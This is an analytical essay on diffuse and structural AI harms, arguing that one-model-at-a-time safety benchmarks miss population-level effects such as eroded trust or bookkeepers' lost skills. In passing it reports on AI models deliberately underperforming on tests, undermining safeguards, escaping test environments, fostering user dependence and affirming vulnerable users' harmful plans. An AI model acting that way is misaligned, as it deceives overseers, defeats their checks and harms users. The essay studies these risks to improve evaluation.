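# Diffuse AI harms and the limits of studying one model at a time

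## What the claim says and what it takes to test it

A diffuse AI harm is one spread over many users, many systems or several years, so no single exchange between a person and an AI system looks seriously wrong. Suppose several thousand people in one town start regularly telling one of four chatbots about their quarrels with a neighbour, a sister or a manager. The replies are kind, acknowledge that the user is upset, and offer a plausible reading of what the other person did. They break no rule, and a reviewer passes every one. Two years later, the town's yearly survey shows that people trust their neighbours less than they used to, and that fewer of them try to talk a dispute through before they complain to the council.

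The town is an invented example. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe a version with one user in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. The user repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted, and the assistant keeps validating the same account. Li, Jiang and Liu offer this as an illustration and do not claim that it happens in every system. The same caution applies to the town. The chatbots may have worn down trust, or trust may have fallen because the largest employer closed, and people who had stopped talking to each other then turned to chatbots. Nobody can tell which happened by rereading the replies.

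### The unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is what researchers observe, compare and draw conclusions about, such as an output, a model, a person or a town. Researchers who use the single reply as their unit can measure what share of replies is rude or false, but they cannot learn that trust between neighbours has fallen, because that trust is not a property of a reply. Much technical safety testing is per-model evaluation, which scores the outputs or abilities of one model by itself. These evaluations often use a benchmark, a standard set of test items that lets researchers compare models.

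Models with the same test results can differ widely in potential harm when the unit of study is a population rather than a single model. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, tested commercial models on mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the threshold for a good reply 12.5% of the time. The researchers then combined the test results with estimates of how many teenagers each product reaches and how severe the situations are. The estimated potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times greater, mostly because they put its share of use at 59%, against 3% for the Anthropic model. These inputs are rough proxies, and the researchers did not observe any injuries.

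*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) sorts evaluations into three layers: what the system can do, how it affects the people who interact with it, and how it affects the society, economy or environment around it. For misinformation, a tester can ask whether a model produces false statements, whether people believe them, and whether trust in the news media changes, but a good result on one question does not answer the others.

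### Three propositions in one claim

Critics of single-model testing often run together three propositions that need separate evidence:

1. Safety research defines failure at the level of one model and one interaction.
2. Some serious harms do not appear at that level.
3. Those harms therefore go unstudied, and nobody answers for them.

A survey of published tests can show what safety researchers count as failure. Checking whether studying one model at a time misses serious harms requires data on outcomes for people and towns. Finding out whether anyone studies those harms or takes responsibility for them requires looking at other research fields, regulators and courts.

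Safety researchers could study one model at a time and miss serious harms that people in other fields still study. Crash tests, for example, score one car in one collision, so they won't detect city smog no matter how many cars are tested. But epidemiologists study exhaust fumes, and governments limit them.

The best count of what safety researchers test comes from Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 143 (68%) rely on isolated exchanges of one prompt and one reply, and 170 (81%) check only for kinds of risk that the designers defined in advance. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. *Reality Check* (2025) reports the same pattern in generative-AI benchmarks in general. But both sources mostly concern the length of the exchange, and even a twenty-turn test may involve only one model. Yu and colleagues did find exceptions, including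 LLMArena, which puts several AI agents together and can reveal herding among them.

The claim is much weaker if it is about how researchers define safety. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the word has already expanded to cover milder harms and entirely new kinds of harm. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), existing lists of AI risks already include harms to society. So the tests have not kept up with the definitions. What companies say their own safety work covers is a third kind of evidence. A narrow test is not necessarily a mistake, either. *Risk of What* argues that safety engineers should take on psychological harms but not systemic ones, because trying to prevent every undesirable social outcome would overextend the discipline, and its methods for identifying and analysing risks would be inadequate.

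Harms that cannot be detected by studying one model at a time are easier to propose than to demonstrate. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, offers two examples of technically sound systems that do damage once an institution deploys them. One is a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended a women's college. This is a poor example of such a harm, because a tester could submit the same application twice, change only the college, and catch the fault in that one model. The other example, social media feeds that maximise engagement and so amplify polarisation, fits better because every post can be permissible while the feed as a whole is one-sided. But Li and colleagues, who draw on the same history, warn that an echo chamber does not necessarily radicalise the people in it.

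*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* describes a different candidate, the erosion of the means by which people and institutions detect, contest and correct error. In a hospital ward where the staff have stopped querying an AI system's suggestions, the system's error rate might be low and steady while the ward gets worse at catching the errors that remain. This mechanism is plausible, which is a reason to measure how well the ward catches errors, but we can't predict the result from the mechanism alone.

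The word "unstudied" is too strong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped to produce, calls the downstream consequences of AI "diffuse and systemic" and says current research greatly under-emphasises their assessment. But it also makes that assessment a research priority, and it cites an analysis by Dai and colleagues of a large online forum about ChatGPT. Posts there about attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists broke the story. Studying a population instead of a model made that pattern visible. Researchers are also developing new instruments. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) sets out to evaluate effects on people, on the ground that single-turn tests obscure behaviour that accumulates over long conversations.

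The more modest claim that researchers study these harms less than their possible size warrants is still defensible. It is based on expert judgement, and a count of studies or funding would give it firmer support. Whether anyone is accountable for the harms is a separate question, because a regulator or a company may be able to act even when nobody is clearly at fault.

### What makes a harm diffuse

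Four features make a harm diffuse, and each of them defeats a different part of ordinary testing.

The effect of any one interaction is small. Researchers express the size of a difference between two groups in standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the typical spread of the outcome from person to person. A study needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* SD at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Detecting a difference of 0.2 SD therefore takes about 400 people per group, while detecting 0.02 SD takes about 40,000, more than most experiments can recruit.

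There are many users, so a shift too slight for anyone to notice in themselves can move a town's average. Scale also turns low rates into large numbers. Yu and colleagues estimate that 4.2% of American teenagers' ChatGPT conversations about self-injury get replies that show too little empathy or understanding, and that this comes to roughly 100,000 interactions a month. (Those replies are individually poor, so the estimate illustrates the arithmetic of scale and nothing more.)

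Each of the several providers has records of only its own conversations, so a person who moves from one chatbot to another leaves part of their history with each company. If one of the four companies in the town changed its product, the other three products would stay the same.

Finally, the decline takes time to show up in the survey. By then, the companies have replaced the models that people were using when it began, and the town has been through two years of other events.

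Li and colleagues give much the same reasons why such harms are hard to see: no striking moment draws attention, the cause is hard to attribute, and the outcome is hard to measure. They point out that these difficulties are not evidence that the risk is absent. But neither are they evidence that it is present, and it is easy to assert a harm that nobody can detect. Li and colleagues also insist that a change in users is not necessarily a harm. Advice is supposed to change people, and studies of AI companions have reported that users feel less lonely for a while after using them. An investigator has to name the adverse outcome and explain why it is adverse. In the town, a drop in attempts to talk disputes through might be a loss, or it might mean that people had stopped putting up with bad landlords.

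A reassuring average can also conceal a rare severe failure, but that is a different problem. A thousand units of harm over a million conversations could mean a tiny harm in each, or a catastrophe in one and no harm in the rest. The Singapore document refers to suicides among psychologically vulnerable people in which language models had sometimes confirmed and supported harmful beliefs and plans. Investigators of such a death can read the conversation. They can also search for the failure by running more and harder tests on the same model, whereas the town's chatbots would simply pass more tests. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) takes this case-by-case approach to 1,331 incidents involving children. Weak age checks, persuasive design and missing crisis procedures often contributed together. But a collection of incidents leaves out any harm that never produces one, however large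 that harm is.

Deliberate misuse differs because somebody intends the damage. The Singapore document cites a Unicef figure of 1.2 million children in 11 countries who disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. This harm is widespread but not diffuse, because every image has a victim and someone who made it.

### Accident, misuse and structure

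The idea that some AI risks don't come from a single failure entered the policy debate largely through a short article on the website Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They objected to sorting every AI risk into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Both labels direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. They leave out how a technology changes people's environment and incentives, including those of careful and well-meaning people.

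Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start the war and widen it. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Their AI example concerns nuclear deterrence. If AI made it easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state might fear losing its ability to strike back and escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

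Incentives can also cause failures that look technical. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned that braking off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad next to its competitors and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

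The article is useful for research because it includes a counterfactual, what would have happened if one agent had behaved differently. Explaining harm as accident or misuse assumes that such a change, like a more careful engineer or a thwarted criminal, would have greatly reduced the chance of harm. The structural view starts from situations in which it would barely change the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

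Structural risk is therefore risk that arises from the way many actors and systems interact, and that changing one person or one system would not remove. Other writers use the term more loosely. Within months, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) used it in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* to cover AI's broader impact on society and its institutions, including joblessness. This looser sense drops the test of whether changing one agent would remove the risk, which is the part a researcher can apply. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised another problem in a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The Uber case shows why that doesn't follow, since people were under real pressure but still chose to disable the brake.

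In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "systemic risk" to mean risk from the wide deployment of AI across society. It is one of the report's three categories of risk, alongside malicious use and malfunctions, and covers effects on jobs and human autonomy. They note that the EU's AI Act uses the term differently, to mean "risks of large-scale harm" from general-purpose models.

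Diffuse, structural and systemic harms overlap but are not the same. A nuclear crisis of the kind Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe would be structural but not diffuse, because it would begin suddenly and do terrible damage. If the town's four chatbots all ran on the same underlying model, the loss of trust would still be diffuse, but changing that model might fix it.

### The order of work

An investigator in the town would first check whether any existing safety test could have detected the harm, because a clean result is evidence only if the test could have produced a bad one. The investigator would then ask whether the damage is the sum of many small failures, which finer tests of single replies might catch, or depends on how the replies combine. The answer helps the investigator choose a unit of study large enough to contain the suspected cause. That may mean following people through months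 of use, measuring several models together, or comparing institutions and whole populations. The investigator can decide whether a single model was an adequate unit only after taking these measurements. They are also needed to determine who can act on the result, since that depends on where the cause lies.

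## Checking whether existing safety tests could detect the harm

Suppose that bookkeepers at small firms each use one of four AI assistants to reconcile accounts. The assistants find mistakes quickly and are nearly always right. After three years, many of the bookkeepers can no longer trace an error through a ledger on their own, which matters when an assistant is wrong or a manager has falsified the records. Critics say safety testing misses this kind of harm, in which users of several assistants gradually lose a skill.

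Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that this is happening, and the assistants have a 95% chance of passing a test of accounting accuracy whether or not the bookkeepers are losing their skill. By Bayes' rule, the investigator's estimate should stay at 20% after a pass, because a pass is equally likely either way. If a different test detects the loss 60% of the time when it is real and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it isn't, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 10%, which is 0.2 × 0.4 divided by (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95).

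Nobody knows these percentages for a real test, but an investigator can often tell from the documents whether the first case or the second is closer:

1. Describe the harm as a change in people or institutions, with a period and a list of the systems involved. (Fewer bookkeepers can find a planted error unaided after three years of using any of four assistants.)
2. Go through the items in a benchmark and ask whether any model would score worse if the harm were happening.
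3. Find the criteria by which a company decides which risks to monitor, and hold the harm against each one.
4. Check what a research agenda includes. For a literature review, check the search terms and the grounds for excluding papers as well.
5. Try to write an entry for an incident database, starting with the date and the name of the system.

Benchmarks and incident databases record results and events, but company criteria and research agendas influence what people look for. A harm outside those criteria and agendas may go unrecorded even if it would be easy to measure.

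### Benchmarks

A benchmark item for these assistants might give them a ledger with one planted error and score whether they find it. All four would do well, but the test doesn't involve bookkeepers, so the scores would be the same even if every bookkeeper in the country had forgotten how to read a ledger. Making the ledgers harder wouldn't change that. The assistants' accuracy may even contribute to the loss of skill, since people have little reason to practise checking a tool that is rarely wrong. Scores could therefore rise while the harm gets worse.

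A tester could get closer to detecting the harm by scoring how an assistant helps. One assistant might point to the suspicious line and explain what is odd about it, while another returns a corrected ledger without comment. The score would at least separate products that give users some practice from products that replace it. But to find out whether it predicts what bookkeepers can do three years later, someone would have to follow bookkeepers for that long and compare their skills with the scores. Tests that run over several sessions with a simulated user would need the same check.

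Researchers have long known that testing the model alone is not enough. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposes three layers of evaluation: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. In the bookkeeping example, the planted error tests capability, watching a bookkeeper work with the assistant evaluates human interaction, and the decline of the skill across the trade is a systemic impact.

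How much evaluation has since moved beyond the model is harder to say than it looks. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, made the first large-scale count of what developers and outsiders report about the social impact of AI models. They examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources that appeared afterwards, 211 of them entirely the work of third parties. They scored the sources on seven subjects:

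- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content
- unequal performance across groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content

A source scored 0 on a subject if it reported no evaluation, and 3 if it described the evaluation in enough detail for a reader to understand it and put it in context. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Only 8% of the developers' reports covered the labour of data workers and moderators at all.

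The study's design probably explains part of this gap. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for each subject, so a paper that ignored bias was unlikely to be included as a paper on bias, whereas a developer's report that ignored bias scored 0. Reuel and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores measure how much detail a source gives, not how good the evaluation was.

For the bookkeepers, the choice of subjects matters more than the scores. Reuel and colleagues took their seven subjects from a taxonomy that separates properties of the model itself from effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality and work. They counted only evaluations of the model's properties. This was sensible, because effects on people depend on where and how a model is used, and the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know that. But it means that even this count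 leaves out evaluations that could have detected the bookkeepers' loss, so we can't conclude from the low scores that such evaluations are rare.

The study does help explain why developers might not run such tests. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that build models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A test of how well customers manage without the product is unlikely to help sell it. Developers have also cut back on reporting. Meta, for example, reported its bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Bias already has established tests, so reporting is less likely for a harm where the developer would first have to invent the test and then wait three years for the result.

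### Google DeepMind's definition of structural risk

Of the AI companies, Google DeepMind states most carefully what its safety plan leaves out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out the company's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches or exceeds 99% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper divides the routes to harm into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and notes that these can overlap and may not cover everything.

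The bookkeepers' loss isn't misuse, because nobody is trying to cause harm. In this paper, misalignment means that an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly, so misalignment could apply if training had taught an assistant to keep its users dependent when its developer wanted the opposite, but the loss could happen without such training. The loss isn't a mistake either, because a mistake would involve "a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm", and the bookkeepers received thousands of outputs over three years, nearly all of them correct.

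The remaining category is structural risks, which Shah and colleagues define as harms "arising from multi-agent dynamics involving multiple people, organizations, or AI systems" that "would not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour", or by fixing one system's alignment or safety controls. Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the paper, also co-wrote the 2019 Lawfare article on accidents, misuse and structure, and the definition keeps that article's counterfactual test.

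Under the definition, whether the harm to the bookkeepers is structural depends on how users are divided among the four assistants. If each assistant has a quarter of the users, redesigning one does nothing for the other three-quarters of the bookkeepers, and the harm is structural. If one assistant has 90% of the users, redesigning it to make people practise might prevent most of the loss, so the harm would not be structural, even though the bookkeepers would have lost the same skill in the same way. An investigator therefore can't classify a harm as structural just by looking at who suffers and how, but also needs to estimate what would have happened if one company had acted differently.

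The counterfactual in the paper's main text is a better guide for research than the description in one of its diagrams, which more loosely defines structural risks as cases where "no single agent is at fault". People can be at fault even when they act under structural pressure, as in the Uber case.

Shah and colleagues define structural risks but put them out of scope. They call these risks "a much bigger category" in which each risk often needs its own approach. They also say that an AI developer is poorly placed to address them, since they often require "new norms or institutions". They exclude mistakes too, saying that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, already works well against them. The plan would therefore not cover the bookkeepers' loss even if it were reclassified as a mistake.

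The plan's second limit is that it covers only severe harm, meaning "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Shah and colleagues explain that such harms need special treatment because it would be too dangerous to wait for them to happen before deciding what to do. With most other harms, presumably, people can observe them first and then respond, so it is reasonable for the plan to leave them out as long as someone is watching for them.

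Shah and colleagues also argue that their work can help with structural risks. If developers learn to train models towards any target they choose, governments can hold models to requirements that are hard to write as exact rules. A regulator could, for example, require accounting assistants to preserve their users' ability to check the books. Alignment techniques would help a company meet that requirement, but they wouldn't reveal that the bookkeepers had a problem.

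### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) covers the company's most capable models, and OpenAI tests each covered model or system before deployment. Under the framework, OpenAI follows three areas of risk most closely: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It adds a risk to this list only if the risk meets all five published criteria. The table applies these criteria to the bookkeepers' loss.

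| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | The bookkeepers' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible | Probably meets it, since people who stop practising tend to get worse |
| Measurable | Tests of model capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm" | Fails, because the capability scores are the same with or without the loss |
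| Severe | Death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Could meet it, but only when summed over many workers and years |
| Net new | An outcome that people could not bring about with older tools, such as those of 2021, at the same scale or cost | Open to dispute, since calculators and spellcheckers may have worn down skills too |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that is "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate" | Fails the first half, and meets the second only if people can't relearn the skill |

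Diffuse harms can meet OpenAI's "severe" criterion more easily than the word suggests, because the damage doesn't have to happen all at once. As a hypothetical example, if 20 million office workers each cost their employers an extra $5,000 a year in errors they would once have caught, the damage would come to $100 billion a year and reach OpenAI's threshold in about two years.

A slow harm can still meet the fifth criterion, which covers speed, if it is irremediable. A bookkeeper who has lost the skill of tracing errors could presumably take a refresher course. If the whole trade stopped teaching the skill and the last people who could teach it retired, recovery would be far harder. But an investigator would have to show this in advance, while those teachers were still around and the problem looked fixable, as slow harms tend to until quite late.

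"Measurable" is the criterion that the bookkeepers' loss fails most clearly, and the loss would still fail it if OpenAI deleted the fifth criterion. OpenAI's tests estimate the most that a determined adversary could get out of a model, using a version that almost never refuses a request. Its safeguards address two main sources of harm, malicious users and misaligned models, but here the bookkeepers are honest and the assistants follow instructions. An investigator could measure the loss by having the bookkeepers work on a ledger without the assistant, but this would test the bookkeepers rather than the model's capabilities, which the criterion requires.

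OpenAI also keeps a second list for areas that do not meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. These include a model's ability to work for long periods without direction, deliberately underperform on tests, and undermine its safeguards. Loss of skill among users is not on that list either.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, which shows how the criteria work in practice. Its stated reasons were that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release. OpenAI also said it would continue to study its models' persuasive and "relational" abilities, including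 their effects on emotional well-being.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. He accepted that persuasion calls partly for a response from society, but denied that this relieves OpenAI of its own part. He has a point about the first reason, because a company may still need to measure its own contribution to a problem that needs a wider solution. The second reason is about the size of the harm, so answering it requires evidence that the harm is bigger than OpenAI thinks.

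In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's critical level for cybersecurity to a new model and linked to the April 2025 announcement. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November 2026 do not include a replacement. OpenAI's stated reasons for the rewrite concern cyberattacks and models that escape their test environments, but the new version may still change the five criteria, so an investigator should reread them when it appears.

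In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, including the EU's AI Act. It covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk OpenAI had dropped from its 2025 Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so both frameworks are in use, with different lists of risks. Neither would obviously cover the bookkeepers, whom nobody has manipulated. But the 2025 framework alone doesn't prove that OpenAI no longer assesses influence on users.

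### Research agendas

Researchers outside the companies can choose their subjects more freely. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the mostly peer-reviewed literature on AI safety up to 1 November 2023 to find out which subjects these researchers chose. They found 2,666 papers by searching two large databases and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, and kept 383 after screening.

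They sorted the papers into eight groups by the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning models that go wrong when their data are mislabelled, distorted or unusual. The second largest dealt with poor monitoring of AI systems, which includes research on how to see inside opaque models, and the third with systems built to the wrong specification. The remaining papers covered weak control over a system's goals, agents that do dangerous things while learning by trial and error, deliberate attacks, conditions that change after training, and, least often, undesirable behaviour such as resisting correction.

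None of the eight is a change in the people who use AI. The closest is probably the work on control, where some researchers study whether a system is safe in the wider setting where people deploy it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mention a worry that opaque systems could diminish human agency. But even if an accounting assistant explained every step it took, its users might still stop reading the explanations.

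The way this review selected its 383 papers limits its use as evidence that safety researchers ignore slow harms. The database search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. A paper called "Deskilling among bookkeepers" could easily contain none of them. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers whose findings applied only to one field of use, which might well have ruled out a study of bookkeepers. The search ended less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, too early for anyone to have followed its users for long. The review is good evidence of what researchers who used the language of safety were working on in 2023, but it can't show whether other people were studying the loss of skills.

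Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh were instead trying to show that AI safety isn't mainly about human extinction, and their review supports this with hundreds of papers on the faults of present systems. But a field can study today's problems and still look for them only inside the model. Writing for Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh recommended that researchers foreground the concrete risks "we can already measure and reduce" while keeping unlikely catastrophes in view. Slow harms could be neglected under that standard too, since much of the problem is that they are hard to measure.

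Some of the disagreement is about who counts as a safety researcher. In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They reject defining the field by future catastrophes or treating it as a branch of safety engineering. On their definition, a labour economist who tests bookkeepers with the AI assistant switched off, with the aim of preventing such harm, is doing AI safety research even if the paper never calls it that. This makes the claim that safety research defines failure at the level of one model false almost by definition. On a narrower definition the claim may be true, but it would be less alarming, because the economist would still be doing the study.

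Recent agendas are broader than the 2023 literature. The bookkeepers' loss would fall under downstream consequences in the Singapore Consensus. It would also fall under systemic risks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as a matter of human autonomy or, if it affected wages and hiring, of jobs. These categories make it harder to claim that nobody has thought of the harm, but detecting it would still require testing the bookkeepers.

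### Incident databases

An incident database collects reports of harm involving AI, often from the news, and files each event separately so that people can count the events and learn from them. Without the date and the name of the system, an editor can't tell whether two newspaper stories describe the same event, and the total means little. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat also has to know which product was involved and what version was running that day. The 2018 Uber crash makes a good entry because it involved one car and one victim on a single evening, and investigators could reconstruct what the software had detected.

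An entry about the bookkeepers would have to give its date as a three-year period with no clear beginning. Four systems were involved, each with several versions, and many of the bookkeepers used more than one. Thousands of people have each lost part of a skill, and most of them haven't noticed. An editor could reasonably reject the entry because it isn't about an event. If the editor accepted it, it would count as one incident, the same as a chatbot insulting a customer.

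The database would be more likely to record a consequence. For example, if an assistant goes offline and a bookkeeper at a building firm misses a forged invoice for £80,000, the incident has a date, a named system and a victim. But the entry would probably attribute the loss to the outage or to the bookkeeper's carelessness. Bookkeepers missed forged invoices before AI assistants existed, so one more case doesn't show whether their skill has declined. Showing a decline would require a rate, such as the share of forged invoices that bookkeepers catch unaided, measured the same way in different years. Incident databases can't provide such a rate because they don't record the days when nothing went wrong.

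Relying on news reports also delays detection. A database that depended on mainstream journalists would have contained few reports from the months when ChatGPT users were already posting about emotional dependence. Lost skills are even harder to detect this way, because people don't complain about losing a skill they don't miss.

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. Unlike incidents, risks don't need a date, so such a list can easily include slow harms. An investigator can use it to check whether others have already described the suspected harm and under what name. Risk databases are easily confused with incident databases, but a risk's inclusion in a taxonomy is not evidence that it has happened to anyone.

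### How far the first proposition holds

The claim that safety research defines failure at the level of one model and one interaction holds well for benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed consist of isolated exchanges, and adding more items of the same sort would not detect the bookkeepers' loss. A weaker form of the claim holds for the two company documents. Both companies look well beyond a single exchange, for example when they monitor users for signs of misuse, but they plan for harm from an identifiable source, usually a bad actor or a misbehaving system. The documents come from only two companies and cover the most severe risks, not all of the companies' safety work. OpenAI says its other safety work addresses many harms below the threshold.

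The proposition is weakest as a claim about how researchers define safety. Google DeepMind's definition of structural risk is one of the clearest available. Shah and colleagues described this risk precisely but decided not to work on it, so they did not overlook it.

There is a good case for narrow criteria. A company can retrain its own model, but it can't change how accountants qualify or make three rivals redesign their products. Narrow criteria also let a company make strong commitments. OpenAI, for example, has promised to halt further development if a model reaches a critical level before adequate safeguards exist. It could hardly make that promise credibly about every harm its products might contribute to. OpenAI justifies its high threshold by arguing that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size.

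This case is strong for fixing the harm but much weaker for measuring it. Each company has months of its own users' conversations, and can see how many bookkeepers have stopped asking why a figure is wrong and now ask only for the corrected ledger. It could let outside researchers study those records, with proper privacy protection, without taking responsibility for the whole trade. Reuel and colleagues found the same division in their narrower field, where third parties often did the more thorough evaluations but depended on developers for facts that only developers had. If a company leaves structural risks to others, it is reasonable to ask it to share the data with them.

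## Testing whether the harm is more than a sum of single failures

Even if the investigator finds good evidence that the four chatbots wore down trust in the town, a safety engineer at one of the companies could still object that this is no reason to stop testing one model at a time. The engineer could argue that the chatbots lowered trust through individual replies, so some of those replies must have done some damage. If the present tests pass those replies, the companies need to improve the tests, but they don't need to change the unit of analysis.

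The engineer infers from a bad total that some contributions were bad, and then that a good enough test of one model would find them. Whether each inference is valid depends on how the contributions combine.

### Harms that simply add up

Imagine that people ask an assistant a billion questions about how and where to vote, and that some get a wrong answer and miss the deadline. Each wrong answer harms one voter, and harms that voter just as much whether or not anyone else got one. The total harm is:

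number of conversations × failure rate × average severity of a failure

When there are several AI assistants, the investigator calculates this figure for each one and adds the results. Yu and colleagues' estimate of potential harm to American teenagers is roughly such a sum.

The engineer is right about such harms. The wrong answers fully explain them, and a tester can find those answers by asking the assistant questions. The model is the right unit of analysis, but the test is often too small.

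Say a tester tries 1,000 prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. So at 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3 million failures in a billion conversations. To bring that upper limit down to one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million prompts without a failure, which is expensive but possible. If an automatic grader wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand, someone would have to check about 3,000 of those answers by hand.

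The calculation also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what people ask. Testers who choose hard questions will find failures sooner, but they can't multiply their failure rate by a billion to estimate the total.

Even critics of testing models in isolation accept that it suits some harms. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that looking at a model alone can answer few questions about safety, because so much depends on where and how people use it. Their essay is mainly about misuse, such as phishing. A phishing email can be an ordinary message that asks an employee to click on a link. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

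But they exclude overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice from their argument, and grant that for these harms "studying models makes sense". Their example is an investigation by the AI Democracy Projects, which found that most models often answered questions about the election incorrectly.

The phishing example doesn't show that the harm is more than a sum. If a thousand phishing emails rob a thousand people, the total is still a thousand separate thefts. Phishing is hard to test for because a tester who reads one email can't tell whether it is part of a theft. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an account is easier to judge after the fact, when its owner may have made hundreds of queries. A tester may therefore need to see many queries to recognise one failure, even when the total harm is only the sum of such failures.

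### Harms from a small shift in everyone

A harm can also add up without any reply being a failure. Suppose a billion people use AI assistants, and a year of use raises everyone's score on a loneliness scale by 0.02 standard deviations (SD). Suppose also that people who score more than 2 SD above the original average are at risk of serious illness. If the scores are normally distributed, the share of people above that threshold rises from 2.28% to about 2.39%, which is about 1.1 million more people.

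None of those people changed by more than 0.02 SD. They all started just short of the threshold, and someone who read their conversations would probably find nothing wrong.

This reasoning comes from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, whose *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) distinguished the causes of individual cases of a disease from the causes of its rate in a population. Rose compared the blood pressure of middle-aged men in two groups, Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Blood pressure varied about as much within one group as within the other, but the whole London distribution was higher. Researchers could therefore fully explain why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another and still not know why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads.

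Rose also showed that people at low risk can account for most of the cases. In the figures he used for Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had so many of the babies that they accounted for 51% of the cases. Mothers aged 40 and over had a risk of at least 13 per 1,000 and accounted for 13% of the cases. Similarly, a company that tests its assistant only on conversations with very lonely people could miss most of the harm if most of it falls on users who seem fine.

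He also warned about exposure that hardly varies. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he pointed out, researchers comparing people with and without lung cancer would conclude that the disease was genetic, because both groups would smoke the same amount. If nearly everybody in the town used a chatbot, comparing trusting and distrustful residents could mislead the investigator for the same reason.

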